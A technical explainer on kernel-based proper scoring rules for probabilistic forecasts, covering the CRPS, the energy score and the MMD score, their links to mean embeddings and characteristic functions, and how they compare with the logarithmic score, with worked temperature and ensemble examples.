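# Kernel scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts: what MMD, the energy score and the CRPS measure, and when they can be computed exactly

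## What is a proper scoring rule, and which ones are built from kernels?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes instead of naming just one. Weather services, flood agencies, banks and epidemiologists routinely issue such forecasts. The forecast probability distribution is called the *predictive distribution*. A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes the predictive distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a single number. In this report, that number is a penalty, so lower is better.

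Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's noon temperature with a normal distribution of mean 14 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the thermometer then reads 17 °C. It is hard to tell from this one reading whether the forecast was bad. The forecast gave a probability of about 7% to a reading of 17 °C or more, so even a forecaster whose distributions are always correct should see a reading at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean about once every fifteen days. We never observe the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature, only one draw from it. But an evaluator can score many forecasts and compare forecasters by their average scores over the same days. This comparison is useful only if the scoring formula gives forecasters no way to gain by misreporting what they believe.

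### Propriety

Write S(P,y) for the score of the forecast P when the outcome is y. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome Y will follow the distribution Q, and considers issuing P. The expected score is S(P,Q) = E S(P,Y), with Y drawn from Q. The rule is *proper* if

S(Q,Q) ≤ S(P,Q) for all P and Q,

so that no report does better on average than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first clear statement of this condition to John McCarthy in 1956, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

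An event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0) shows how easily a sensible-looking formula fails. The forecast is then one number p, the probability of the event. Let the forecaster believe in a probability q. The Brier score, (p − y)², has expected value

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q and nowhere else. The absolute error |p − y| has expected value q + p(1 − 2q). That is a straight line in p, so its minimum lies at an end: p = 0 if q is below one half, p = 1 if q is above it. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Under the Brier score the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. The question "Why square anything?" once prompted a short note on rain forecasts, *Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), and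 this calculation is one answer to it.

Using an improper rule can badly distort a forecast in practice. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, used 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each containing five runs of a weather model and the pressure later observed. They turned each set of runs into a normal forecast whose standard deviation was r times that of the runs, and looked for the r with the best average score under each rule. The runs were known to be too close together, with typical errors about 1.55 times what their spread suggested. Four proper rules put the best r between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper rules, which reward probability density at or near the observed value, put it at 0.05 and 0.02, so tuning a forecast by either would have removed nearly all of its uncertainty.

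Many scoring rules are proper, and they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule matters. Kernels provide a large family of proper rules.

### From a kernel to a score

A *kernel* is a symmetric function k(x,x') that measures how alike two outcomes are. It is *positive definite* if, for any finite list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights a₁, …, aₙ,

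Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≥ 0.

The condition makes k act like an inner product, so that squared lengths computed from it never come out negative. Let X and X' be independent draws from the forecast P. The *kernel score* is

S_k(P,y) = E k(X,X') − 2 E k(X,y) + k(y,y).

Propriety follows almost at once. Let Y and Y' be independent draws from Q, the forecaster's belief. The expected cost of issuing P, beyond the cost of issuing Q, works out as

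S_k(P,Q) − S_k(Q,Q) = E k(X,X') − 2 E k(X,Y) + E k(Y,Y').

The right-hand side is the double sum above in continuous form, with the difference between P and Q as the weights, so it cannot be negative. This excess is called the *divergence* of the score. The score is strictly proper if the divergence is zero only when P = Q, which is not true for every kernel. For example, when outcomes are single numbers, the kernel k(x,x') = xx' gives a score equal to the squared error of the forecast's mean. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the mean of the forecast.

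Many authors start from a distance instead of a similarity. Define

h(x,x') = k(x,x) + k(x',x') − 2k(x,x').

Then, provided the expectations are finite,

E h(X,y) = E k(X,X) + k(y,y) − 2 E k(X,y),

½ E h(X,X') = E k(X,X) − E k(X,X'),

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

E h(X,y) − ½ E h(X,X') = E k(X,X') − 2 E k(X,y) + k(y,y) = S_k(P,y).

A function h can be used this way exactly when it is *conditionally negative definite*, meaning that the double sum with h in place of k is never positive when the weights add up to zero.

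The distance form is the easier one to read. E h(X,y) is the *observation term*. It compares the forecast with what happened, and it is low when the forecast put its probability near y. The quantity ½ E h(X,X') is the *self term*, which compares the forecast with itself. The formula subtracts it, so a spread-out forecast earns a credit. In the kernel form the same comparison appears as + E k(X,X'), a charge for concentration. (The two forms may divide the total a little differently between the terms, because E k(X,X) cancels in the subtraction.)

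Without the self term, a forecaster can always minimize the expected score with a point forecast, which puts all its probability on one value, however uncertain they are. This is because the expected observation term is linear in P. The binary event is an example. With h equal to 1 for different outcomes and 0 for equal ones, the observation term is |p − y|, the self term is p(1 − p), and their difference is the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery found the same fault in a criterion that statisticians had used to compare models, the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance. That sum is E (X − y)², an observation term with no self term subtracted.

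### Three kernel scores, and one score that is not

If outcomes are single numbers and h(x,x') = |x − x'|, the result is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS(P,y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|.

The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it has the same unit as the outcome. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. The table below shows the CRPS for the 17 °C reading under normal forecasts centred on 14 °C with different spreads. The last column gives the long-run average CRPS if the temperature really follows the normal distribution with mean 14 °C and standard deviation 2 °C.

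| Forecast standard deviation (°C) | Observation term | Self term | CRPS at 17 °C | Long-run average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 2.26 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 4.51 | 2.31 | 2.07 |

(Some last digits are slightly off because each entry is rounded separately.) The forecast with a spread of 4 °C scores best on this one day because the day was unusual, but the honest forecast, with a spread of 2 °C, scores best on average over many days.

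The *energy score* extends the same formula to vector outcomes, such as the temperatures at ten stations, by replacing the absolute difference with the Euclidean distance. Its kernel is k(x,x') = (|x| + |x'| − |x − x'|)/2, where |·| is the Euclidean norm. Gneiting and Raftery, who introduced the score, allow the distance to be raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2. The usual power is 1, and the CRPS is then the energy score in one dimension.

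A third choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x,x') = exp(−|x − x'|²/(2l²)). The *bandwidth* l sets how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. The kernel is 1 for identical outcomes, about 0.61 for outcomes one bandwidth apart and about 0.01 at three bandwidths. The resulting score is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a kernel-based distance between distributions, measured from P to a point mass at y. It has no unit, is strictly proper and always lies between 0 and 2. Here "MMD score" means this score or its counterpart for another bounded kernel. All three scores are squared distances, but they differ in what they count as far apart. The recipe also works for outcomes that are not ordinary numbers or vectors. For example, taking h to be the angle between two directions gives a proper score for forecasts of wind direction.

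The best-known proper rule, the *logarithmic score* −log p(y), where p is now the forecast's probability density, is not a kernel score. It is strictly proper and underlies maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models. Its divergence is asymmetric. Forecasting 50% for an event whose true probability is 90% raises the expected score by 0.37 compared with forecasting the true probability, while forecasting 90% when the true probability is 50% raises it by 0.51. A kernel score's divergence is unchanged when P and Q are swapped. With the Brier score, for example, the increase is 0.16 in both cases. Waghmare and Ziegel prove conversely that, under mild conditions, which include allowing point forecasts, any proper rule with a symmetric divergence is a kernel score up to a term that depends only on y.

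### The three shapes of a forecast

Both terms of a kernel score are expectations, and how hard they are to compute depends on how the forecast is given. If the forecast is a formula, like the normal distribution above, the terms are integrals. These may have a *closed form*, an expression in standard functions that needs no numerical integration or sampling.

A forecast may instead be an *ensemble*, a finite set of m possible outcomes. Weather centres produce ensembles by running a model from slightly different starting states, and statisticians produce them by simulation. The integrals become sums over members and pairs of members, which a computer can calculate exactly. The result is the ensemble's score, which may differ from the score of the distribution the members came from.

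The forecast may also be an average of models. A Bayesian statistician who is unsure of a model's parameter θ averages the distributions P_θ, weighting each by the probability of θ given past data. If Q now denotes that weighting, the average is the *predictive mixture* P_Q. Its self term averages over all pairs of models, so a closed form for each model separately is not enough.

### History and conventions

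Weather forecasters were the first to work on scoring probabilistic forecasts. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for events and categories in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and wrote that verification had been controversial for more than half a century. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, objected that the existing rules for continuous quantities used the density at the exact value that occurred and ignored the probability close by. They instead applied the quadratic rule to the event "the outcome is at most u" and integrated over every threshold u, which yields the CRPS. The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), is the usual citation. Morris Eaton had a general kernel score by 1982. Gneiting and Raftery's report, published in a journal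 in 2007, presented the energy score and a general theorem, and in the same year Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, presented kernel scores as a generalisation of Brier's. Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed the MMD separately in 2006 as a statistic for two-sample testing, which means deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Zawadzki and Lahaie (2015), in *Nonparametric Scoring Rules*, explained the link and used it to score forecasters who report a sample instead of a formula. Later work, such as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), starts from the general class.

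Because of this mixed history, the literature contains several versions of the same formula. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on y, changes its value but not the ranking of forecasts or the forecaster's incentives. A reader who combines a formula from one paper with a kernel from another can therefore easily be off by a factor of 2. For example, the scoringrules documentation page *The theory of proper scoring rules* halves the score but doubles the energy kernel, so its energy score agrees with the one above, while its Gaussian kernel score is half the MMD score.

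| Source | Formula as written there | How to obtain S_k |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid | squared kernel distance from the forecast to a point mass at the outcome | no change |
| Waghmare and Ziegel | E h(X,y) − ½ E h(X,X') | no change; if h = −k, double it and add k(y,y) |
| scoringrules | ½ k(y,y) + ½ E k(X,X') − E k(X,y) | double it |
| Gneiting and Raftery | ½ E h(X,X') − E h(X,y), higher is better | reverse the sign |
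| Zawadzki and Lahaie | E k(X,y) − ½ E k(X,X'), higher is better | multiply by −2 and add k(y,y) |

In the rows with h, h is defined from k as above. The order of the arguments also varies. Dawid writes the outcome before the forecast, so in his S(P,Q), P is the truth and Q is the forecast. Bandwidth conventions differ as well, since the Gaussian kernel is also written as exp(−γ|x − x'|²), with γ = 1/(2l²).

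## What do the CRPS, the energy score and the MMD score measure?

A kernel score is a squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Its average over many outcomes converges to the squared distance between the forecast and the distribution that produces the outcomes, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. Each score compares distributions by comparing functions that represent them. The CRPS uses the cumulative distribution function, the energy score uses the cumulative distribution function along every direction in space, and the Gaussian MMD score uses a blurred density.

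### Distributions as points

Every positive definite kernel k comes with a space of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, in which functions have lengths and inner products just as ordinary vectors do. The outcome x corresponds to the function k(·,x), whose value at x' is k(x',x). The inner product of two such functions is the kernel itself:

⟨k(·,x), k(·,x')⟩ = k(x,x').

A distribution P corresponds to the average of the functions that belong to its outcomes,

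K_P(x) = E k(X,x).

The function K_P is the *mean embedding* of P. It is useful because its inner product with any function f in the space equals E f(X), so K_P alone determines the mean, under P, of every function in the space (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*).

Multiplying out the squared distance between K_P and the function for the outcome y gives the kernel score:

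‖K_P − k(·,y)‖² = E k(X,X') − 2 E k(X,y) + k(y,y) = S_k(P,y).

Now let the outcome Y vary according to Q. The average squared distance from a fixed point to a random point equals the squared distance to the random point's mean, plus the random point's variance. This holds in a space of functions as it does in the plane. The random point here is k(·,Y) and its mean is K_Q, so

S_k(P,Q) = ‖K_P − K_Q‖² + E‖k(·,Y) − K_Q‖².

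The last term equals E k(Y,Y) − E k(Y,Y'), or ½ E h(Y,Y'). It does not depend on P, and it is the average score of a forecast that equals Q. The other term is the divergence, which for every kernel score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD²(P,Q). In the temperature example of the previous section, the forecast with a standard deviation of 4 °C had a long-run average CRPS of 1.31. The weather's own variability accounts for 1.13 of this, and the wrong spread for only 0.18.

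The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from another expression for the same distance:

MMD(P,Q) = max { E f(X) − E f(Y) : ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }.

The difference between the means of f under P and Q is the inner product of f with K_P − K_Q. Among functions of length 1, it is largest when f points in the direction of K_P − K_Q, and that largest value is the MMD. If a forecast's MMD from the true distribution is 0.1, its mean for any function of length 1 is therefore off by at most 0.1.

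This assumes that the mean embedding exists. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, give a sufficient condition, that E √k(X,X) is finite, and show that this condition holds for every distribution exactly when the kernel is bounded. The Gaussian kernel has k(x,x) = 1, so it always satisfies the condition. For the energy kernel, k(x,x) = |x|, so the condition excludes very heavy-tailed distributions.

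### When the distance is zero only for equal distributions

Two different distributions can have the same mean embedding, in which case they receive the same score for every outcome. The simplest example is the linear kernel xx' from the previous section. Its embedding is K_P(x) = m_P x, where m_P is the mean of P, and its divergence is (m_P − m_Q)².

A richer kernel may only postpone the problem. For k(x,x') = (1 + xx')² the embedding is 1 + 2 m_P x + E(X²) x², and the divergence is

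2(m_P − m_Q)² + (E X² − E Y²)².

This score depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance. A forecast that puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1 therefore gets the same score as a standard normal forecast, whatever the outcome.

A kernel is *characteristic* if K_P = K_Q only when P = Q. For bounded kernels, this is equivalent to strict propriety of the score, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* explains. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a kernel is characteristic if the double integral of k(x,x') against any finite signed weighting of outcomes, such as P − Q, is positive unless the weighting is zero everywhere. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels satisfy this condition. It resembles positive definiteness, but checking finite lists of points is not enough to establish it, because a weighting may be spread over a continuum.

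Like the CRPS, the energy score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. Some restriction on the forecasts is needed because the energy kernel is unbounded.

### Three forms of the CRPS

The formula for the CRPS in terms of expected distances gives little hint that Matheson and Winkler built the score from Brier scores. One identity connects the two. For any numbers a and b,

|a − b| = ∫ (1{a ≤ u} − 1{b ≤ u})² du,

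where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two indicators differ exactly when u lies between a and b, so the integral is the length of that interval. Let F(u) be the forecast probability of an outcome of at most u, and write I(u) for 1{y ≤ u}. Taking expectations inside the integral gives

E|X − y| = ∫ [F(u) + I(u) − 2F(u)I(u)] du,

½ E|X − X'| = ∫ [F(u) − F(u)²] du.

Subtract the second line from the first. Since I(u)² = I(u), what remains is a perfect square:

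CRPS(P,y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'| = ∫ (F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du.

The integral is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and that of a point mass at the outcome y, which jumps from 0 to 1 at y, integrated over all thresholds u. It is also Matheson and Winkler's sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, weighted equally.

Suppose an ensemble has members 1 and 3, and the outcome is 2. The forecast's cumulative distribution function F is 0 below 1, one half from 1 up to 3, and 1 from 3 onward.

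* By the integral, the gap is ½ − 0 between 1 and 2, and ½ − 1 between 2 and 3. Its square is ¼ on both intervals, each of length 1, so the CRPS is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
* By the distances, both members lie 1 away from the outcome, so E|X − y| = 1. The four ordered pairs of members are 0, 2, 2 and 0 apart, so E|X − X'| = 1. The CRPS is 1 − ½ = 0.5.

The distance form here scores the two-point distribution itself. If the two members instead represent a larger unseen distribution, a different correction applies, as explained in the section on finite samples.

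The same score can also be written with quantiles. If q(a) is the forecast's quantile at level a, then

CRPS(P,y) = 2 ∫₀¹ (1{q(a) ≥ y} − a)(q(a) − y) da,

and the integrand is the standard penalty for a quantile forecast. In the example, the quantile is 1 for levels up to one half and 3 above. Each half contributes 1/8 to the integral, and twice 1/4 is again 0.5.

The three forms agree whenever the forecast has a finite mean. A Cauchy forecast has such heavy tails that E|X − y| and E|X − X'| are both infinite, so the distance form becomes infinity minus infinity. The integral is still finite, because the squared gap shrinks like 1/u² for large |u|.

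The identity for |a − b| also shows what the CRPS does in terms of embeddings. It turns each outcome into a step function, and the average of the step functions of a distribution is its cumulative distribution function. The divergence is therefore

∫ (F(u) − G(u))² du,

with G the cumulative distribution function of the truth. This is zero only if F and G coincide, which proves strict propriety directly.

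### The energy score and the energy distance

In several dimensions there is no single natural order of outcomes, so cumulative distribution functions are awkward, but distances still make sense. The divergence of the energy score is

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X'| − ½ E|Y − Y'|.

This is half of a quantity that statisticians know as the *energy distance*,

2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X'| − E|Y − Y'|,

which Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo introduced in 2004, as did Ludwig Baringhaus and Carsten Franz independently. Statisticians used it for two-sample testing, as researchers in machine learning used the MMD, and for some years the relation between the two was unclear. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, settled it. Their theorem states that

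energy distance = 2 MMD²,

for the kernel k(x,x') = (|x| + |x'| − |x − x'|)/2, provided both distributions have finite means. The proof takes a few lines. Substitute h(x,x') = k(x,x) + k(x',x') − 2k(x,x') into the double integral of h against P − Q. The terms k(x,x) and k(x',x') each depend on one variable only, and they vanish because P − Q has total weight zero. The argument works for any kernel, so every MMD is also an energy distance for its own h.

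The energy kernel depends on the origin, but the energy score does not change when the forecast and the outcome are shifted by the same amount. The choice of origin is arbitrary, since Sejdinovic and colleagues show that replacing |x| and |x'| by the distances to any other fixed point gives a different kernel with the same h, and hence the same MMD. Both scoringrules and *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) omit the factor of one half from the energy kernel, so S_k with their kernel is twice the energy score.

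The energy score is an average of CRPS values. Project the forecast and the outcome onto a line through the origin and compute the CRPS along that line, then average over all directions of the line. The average length of a projected vector is a fixed fraction of its true length, 2/π in two dimensions and 1/2 in three. Every distance in the formula therefore shrinks by the same factor, and in the plane

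energy score = (π/2) × average CRPS over directions.

The energy score compares the forecast's cumulative distribution functions along all directions, including oblique ones, where these functions depend on how the coordinates vary together.

### The MMD score and blurred densities

For the Gaussian kernel the corresponding picture uses densities. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation l/√2 to X and to Y, and let p_l and q_l be the densities of the two sums. Then, for outcomes that are single numbers,

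MMD²(P,Q) = √(2π) l ∫ (p_l(x) − q_l(x))² dx.

The formula holds because the integral of the product of two normal bumps, each with standard deviation l/√2, is a Gaussian function of the distance between their centres, with standard deviation l. For a single outcome y, q_l is one such bump centred at y. The bandwidth l thus sets the amount of blurring, which removes details much narrower than l before the comparison.

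The ensemble with members 1 and 3 shows the difference from the CRPS:

| Outcome | CRPS | Gaussian MMD score, l = 1 | Gaussian MMD score, l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 1.57 | 1.50 |

The CRPS is 0.5 for any outcome between the two members. The MMD score with a bandwidth of 1 is best for an outcome halfway between them, because the blurred bumps around the members overlap enough. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the bumps leave a gap, and the halfway outcome scores much worse than an outcome equal to one of the members. Far from the ensemble, the CRPS grows by one unit for each unit of distance, while both MMD scores level off. These comparisons score one forecast on several outcomes. A later section covers how the bandwidth changes the ranking of competing forecasts.

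As the bandwidth l shrinks to zero, the blurring disappears and MMD²/(√(2π) l) tends to ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx, the integrated squared difference between the unblurred densities. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove this limit for bounded densities, and for several other kernels as well as the Gaussian. When l is very large, the kernel is nearly 1 − (x − x')²/(2l²), and l² MMD² tends to (m_P − m_Q)² if the variances are finite. A Gaussian score with a very large bandwidth is therefore close to the squared error of the mean in practice, although it is still strictly proper.

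### Which differences count: the view from frequencies

A third way of turning a distribution into a function, the *characteristic function*, covers all three scores. For a distribution P it is f_P(u) = E exp(iuX), where i is the imaginary unit. It breaks the distribution into waves, much as a Fourier transform does with a sound. The value at frequency u shows how unevenly the probability lies along a wave of length 2π/u. Low frequencies reflect broad features of the distribution, such as its location and spread, and high frequencies reflect narrow peaks and gaps. In several dimensions, u is a vector and uX becomes an inner product.

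A kernel is *translation-invariant* if k(x,x') depends only on x − x'. By a theorem of Salomon Bochner, a continuous kernel of this kind is a sum of waves with non-negative weights w(u):

k(x,x') = ∫ exp(iu(x − x')) w(u) du.

Insert this into the three expectations that make up the MMD. Because the draws are independent, E exp(iu(X − Y)) is the product of f_P(u) and the complex conjugate of f_Q(u), and the three terms combine into one square:

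MMD²(P,Q) = ∫ |f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² w(u) du.

The score has the same form, with exp(iuy) in place of f_Q(u). For the CRPS and the energy score the total weight is infinite, so Bochner's theorem does not apply, but a version of the formula still holds. Gneiting and Raftery give this version for the energy score, including the exact constant. In the table, r is the distance between two outcomes and s is the length of u.

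| Score | Kernel k, or distance h | Weight for single numbers | Weight in d dimensions, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian MMD | k = exp(−r²/(2l²)) | (l/√(2π)) exp(−l²u²/2) | exp(−l²s²/2) |
| Laplace MMD | k = exp(−r/l) | l/(π(1 + l²u²)) | (1 + l²s²)^(−(d+1)/2) |
| CRPS and energy score | h = r | 1/(2πu²) | s^(−(d+1)) |

(A reader who checks the Gaussian row against Waghmare and Ziegel will find the weight exp(−λs²) for the kernel exp(−r²/λ). The exponent should be −λs²/4.)

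The weights determine what each score responds to. The Gaussian weight is almost zero at frequencies beyond a few multiples of 1/l, so fine detail hardly counts. The Laplace weight falls off only like 1/u², so fine detail still counts. The CRPS weight has the same tail at high frequencies, but it grows without limit near zero, which is why a forecast in the wrong place scores worse the further away it is. The Laplace score multiplied by l/2 tends to the CRPS as l grows, so a Laplace score with a very large bandwidth is nearly proportional to the CRPS.

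The table shows the divergence between a standard normal distribution and an altered version of it, with l = 1 for the two bounded kernels. The altered version is either shifted or has its density multiplied by 1 + sin(νx), which adds a strong ripple of wavelength 2π/ν without changing the total probability.

| Change to the standard normal distribution | CRPS | Gaussian MMD² | Laplace MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
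| Shift by 1 | 0.271 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| Shift by 10 | 8.87 | 1.155 | 0.855 |
| Shift by 20 | 18.87 | 1.155 | 0.855 |
| Ripple of wavelength 1.26 (ν = 5) | 0.0060 | 0.00007 | 0.0115 |
| Ripple of wavelength 0.63 (ν = 10) | 0.0014 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0028 |

The patterns within each column can be compared across columns, but the absolute sizes cannot, because the CRPS has a unit and the MMD has none. Halving the wavelength of the ripple cuts the CRPS and Laplace divergences to about a quarter, but it cuts the Gaussian divergence by a factor of roughly 70 billion. Increasing the shift from 10 to 20 more than doubles the CRPS divergence and leaves the others unchanged.

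The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the score remains strictly proper, but no realistic number of outcomes would reveal a difference as small as 10⁻¹⁵. Strict propriety guarantees that the honest forecast scores best in the long run, but it doesn't limit how many outcomes that takes. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the kernel, there are always clearly different distributions whose MMD is arbitrarily small. They construct them by making the distributions differ at high frequencies.

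The frequency weights also determine whether a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel is characteristic. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that it is characteristic exactly when every interval of frequencies (or every ball, in several dimensions) has some weight. The kernel cos(x − x') is not characteristic because all its weight is on the frequencies 1 and −1. Point forecasts at 0 and 2π, for example, get the same score whatever the outcome. The kernel sin(x − x')/(x − x') is not characteristic either. It has no weight on frequencies above 1, so distributions that differ only at those frequencies get the same score. A kernel can have zero weight at isolated frequencies and still be characteristic. Any continuous translation-invariant kernel that is zero beyond some distance, but not zero everywhere, is characteristic.

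### What singles out kernel scores, the CRPS and the energy score

The previous section mentioned Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem that, under mild conditions, only kernel scores have a symmetric divergence. There are three conditions. The expected score of an honest forecast must be finite, and no expected score may be −∞. The rule must accept every point forecast. Finally, the score must respond continuously when a forecaster mixes a little of one distribution into another. (In technical terms, the supergradients of the honest forecaster's expected score are weakly continuous along such mixtures.)

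The condition on point forecasts excludes the quadratic score for densities, ∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y). This score is proper and has the symmetric divergence ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx, but it is not a kernel score because it is undefined for point forecasts, which have no density. It is still related to the Gaussian MMD score. If that score is divided by √(2π) l and l goes to zero, the two terms that involve the forecast converge to the quadratic score, while the remaining term, k(y,y)/(√(2π) l), grows to infinity. The quadratic score is therefore a limit of kernel scores only after this last term is removed.

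Symmetry also rules out the absolute error of the forecast's median as a kernel score, as *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes, even though the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Let P be certain of 0, and let Q give probability 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1, so that its median is 1. If Q is true, the expected error is 0.6 for forecasting P and 0.4 for forecasting Q, an excess of 0.2. If P is true, the expected error is 1 for forecasting Q and 0 for forecasting P, so the excess is 1 and the score is not symmetric.

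A quicker check often suffices to show that a score is not a kernel score. Under a kernel score, a point forecast at z scores the same when y occurs as a point forecast at y does when z occurs. One weighted variant of the CRPS conditions the forecast on a weight function w, then multiplies the penalty by w(y), the weight at the outcome y. For a point forecast at z, this score is |z − y| w(y), which generally changes when z and y are swapped, so it is not a kernel score, although it is proper.

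Among kernel scores, translation invariance and a rule about units are enough to pick out the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel first show that every translation-invariant kernel score has the form

S(P,y) = (y − m_P)ᵀ B (y − m_P) + ∫ |f_P(u) − exp(iu·y)|² dμ(u),

up to a term in y alone. Here B is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and μ is a weighting of frequencies, possibly with infinite total near zero. Each such score is thus a squared error of the mean, a weighted gap between characteristic functions, or a sum of the two.

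A score is *homogeneous* of degree α if multiplying the forecast and the outcome by any c > 0 multiplies the score by c^α. On the line, the weight at frequency u must then be proportional to 1/|u|^(1+α). The integral converges near zero only if α < 2, and at high frequencies only if α > 0. For degree 1 the weight must be a multiple of 1/u², which is the weight of the CRPS, so the CRPS is the only translation-invariant kernel score on the line that is homogeneous of degree 1, apart from constant multiples.

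Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8, and the added 32 degrees have no effect, so rankings stay the same. A Gaussian MMD score is guaranteed to keep its rankings only if the evaluator also multiplies the bandwidth by 1.8, because leaving it at l = 1 after changing units gives a different score.

In several dimensions, Waghmare and Ziegel also require the score to be *isotropic*, meaning that rotating the forecast and the outcome together doesn't change it. The only homogeneous, isotropic, translation-invariant kernel scores are then the energy scores with powers strictly between 0 and 2, again up to constant multiples. The exception is degree 2, where the weighting μ vanishes and the score reduces to the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper.

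There can be good reasons to drop any of these three requirements. A flood agency, for example, may care mainly about high water levels. It can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives some thresholds more weight than others in the integral of Brier scores. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* shows that this is a kernel score with h(x,x') = |v(x) − v(x')| for an increasing function v. Counting only thresholds above 2, for instance, means replacing every value below 2 by 2 and then computing the ordinary CRPS. An ensemble with members 1 and 3 then becomes 2 and 3, and its score at the outcome 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The weighted score is deliberately not translation-invariant.

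Isotropy is hard to justify if the coordinates of an outcome have different units, as in a forecast of temperature and wind speed. Because the energy score is homogeneous, rescaling all coordinates by the same factor multiplies every score by the same constant and preserves the rankings. Converting only the temperature to Fahrenheit does not multiply every score by the same constant, and can reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

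## Why use a kernel score instead of the logarithmic score?

The logarithmic score −log p(y) is the default in much of statistics because minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood. Replacing it with a kernel score changes which errors are penalized heavily. The table shows this for the forecast N(0,1) and outcomes increasingly far from its centre. The MMD score uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.

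| Outcome y | Logarithmic score | CRPS | MMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 | 1.057 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.44 | 1.428 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 | 1.575 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.44 | 1.577 |

Suppose the forecast is a standard normal distribution and the outcome is y. The logarithmic score is 0.92 + y²/2. For large positive y, the CRPS is very nearly y − 0.56, and the MMD score with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 levels off at 1 + 1/√3. Moving the outcome from 5 to 10 therefore adds 37.5 to the logarithmic score, 5 to the CRPS and less than 0.003 to the MMD score.

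The logarithmic score measures how improbable the forecast made the outcome. It grows quadratically here because the normal distribution has thin tails. If the forecast is instead a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is a bell curve with heavier tails, the logarithmic score at y = 5 falls from 13.42 to 8.47. The probability of an outcome of 5 or more is 1 in 3.5 million under the normal forecast and 1 in 8,700 under the logistic one. The CRPS is almost the same for both, and at 4.45 the logistic forecast scores slightly worse than the normal one at 4.44, even though it made such an outcome much more probable.

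The CRPS mainly measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, but the MMD score does so only within a few bandwidths. Suppose the outcome is 10 and the forecasts are N(0,1) and N(1,1). The second forecast is closer, and its logarithmic score is better by 9.5 and its CRPS by 1, but its MMD score, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, is better by only about two billionths.

### Forecasts without a density

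The logarithmic score requires a density at the outcome, and many forecasts have none. For example, an ensemble with members −1 and 1 has a CRPS of 5 − ½ = 4.5 at y = 5. To compute a logarithmic score, the evaluator must first turn the members into a density, for instance by centring a normal curve on each. The score is then 9.61 if the curves have a standard deviation of 1, and 32.92 if they have a standard deviation of 0.5. Smoothing also gives forecasters a reason to misreport, because a forecaster who knows that the evaluator will widen the sample does best by submitting one that is too narrow. Zawadzki and Lahaie avoid both problems by putting the submitted sample straight into the kernel score. A Gaussian kernel also has a bandwidth, but it is part of the score and does not alter the forecast.

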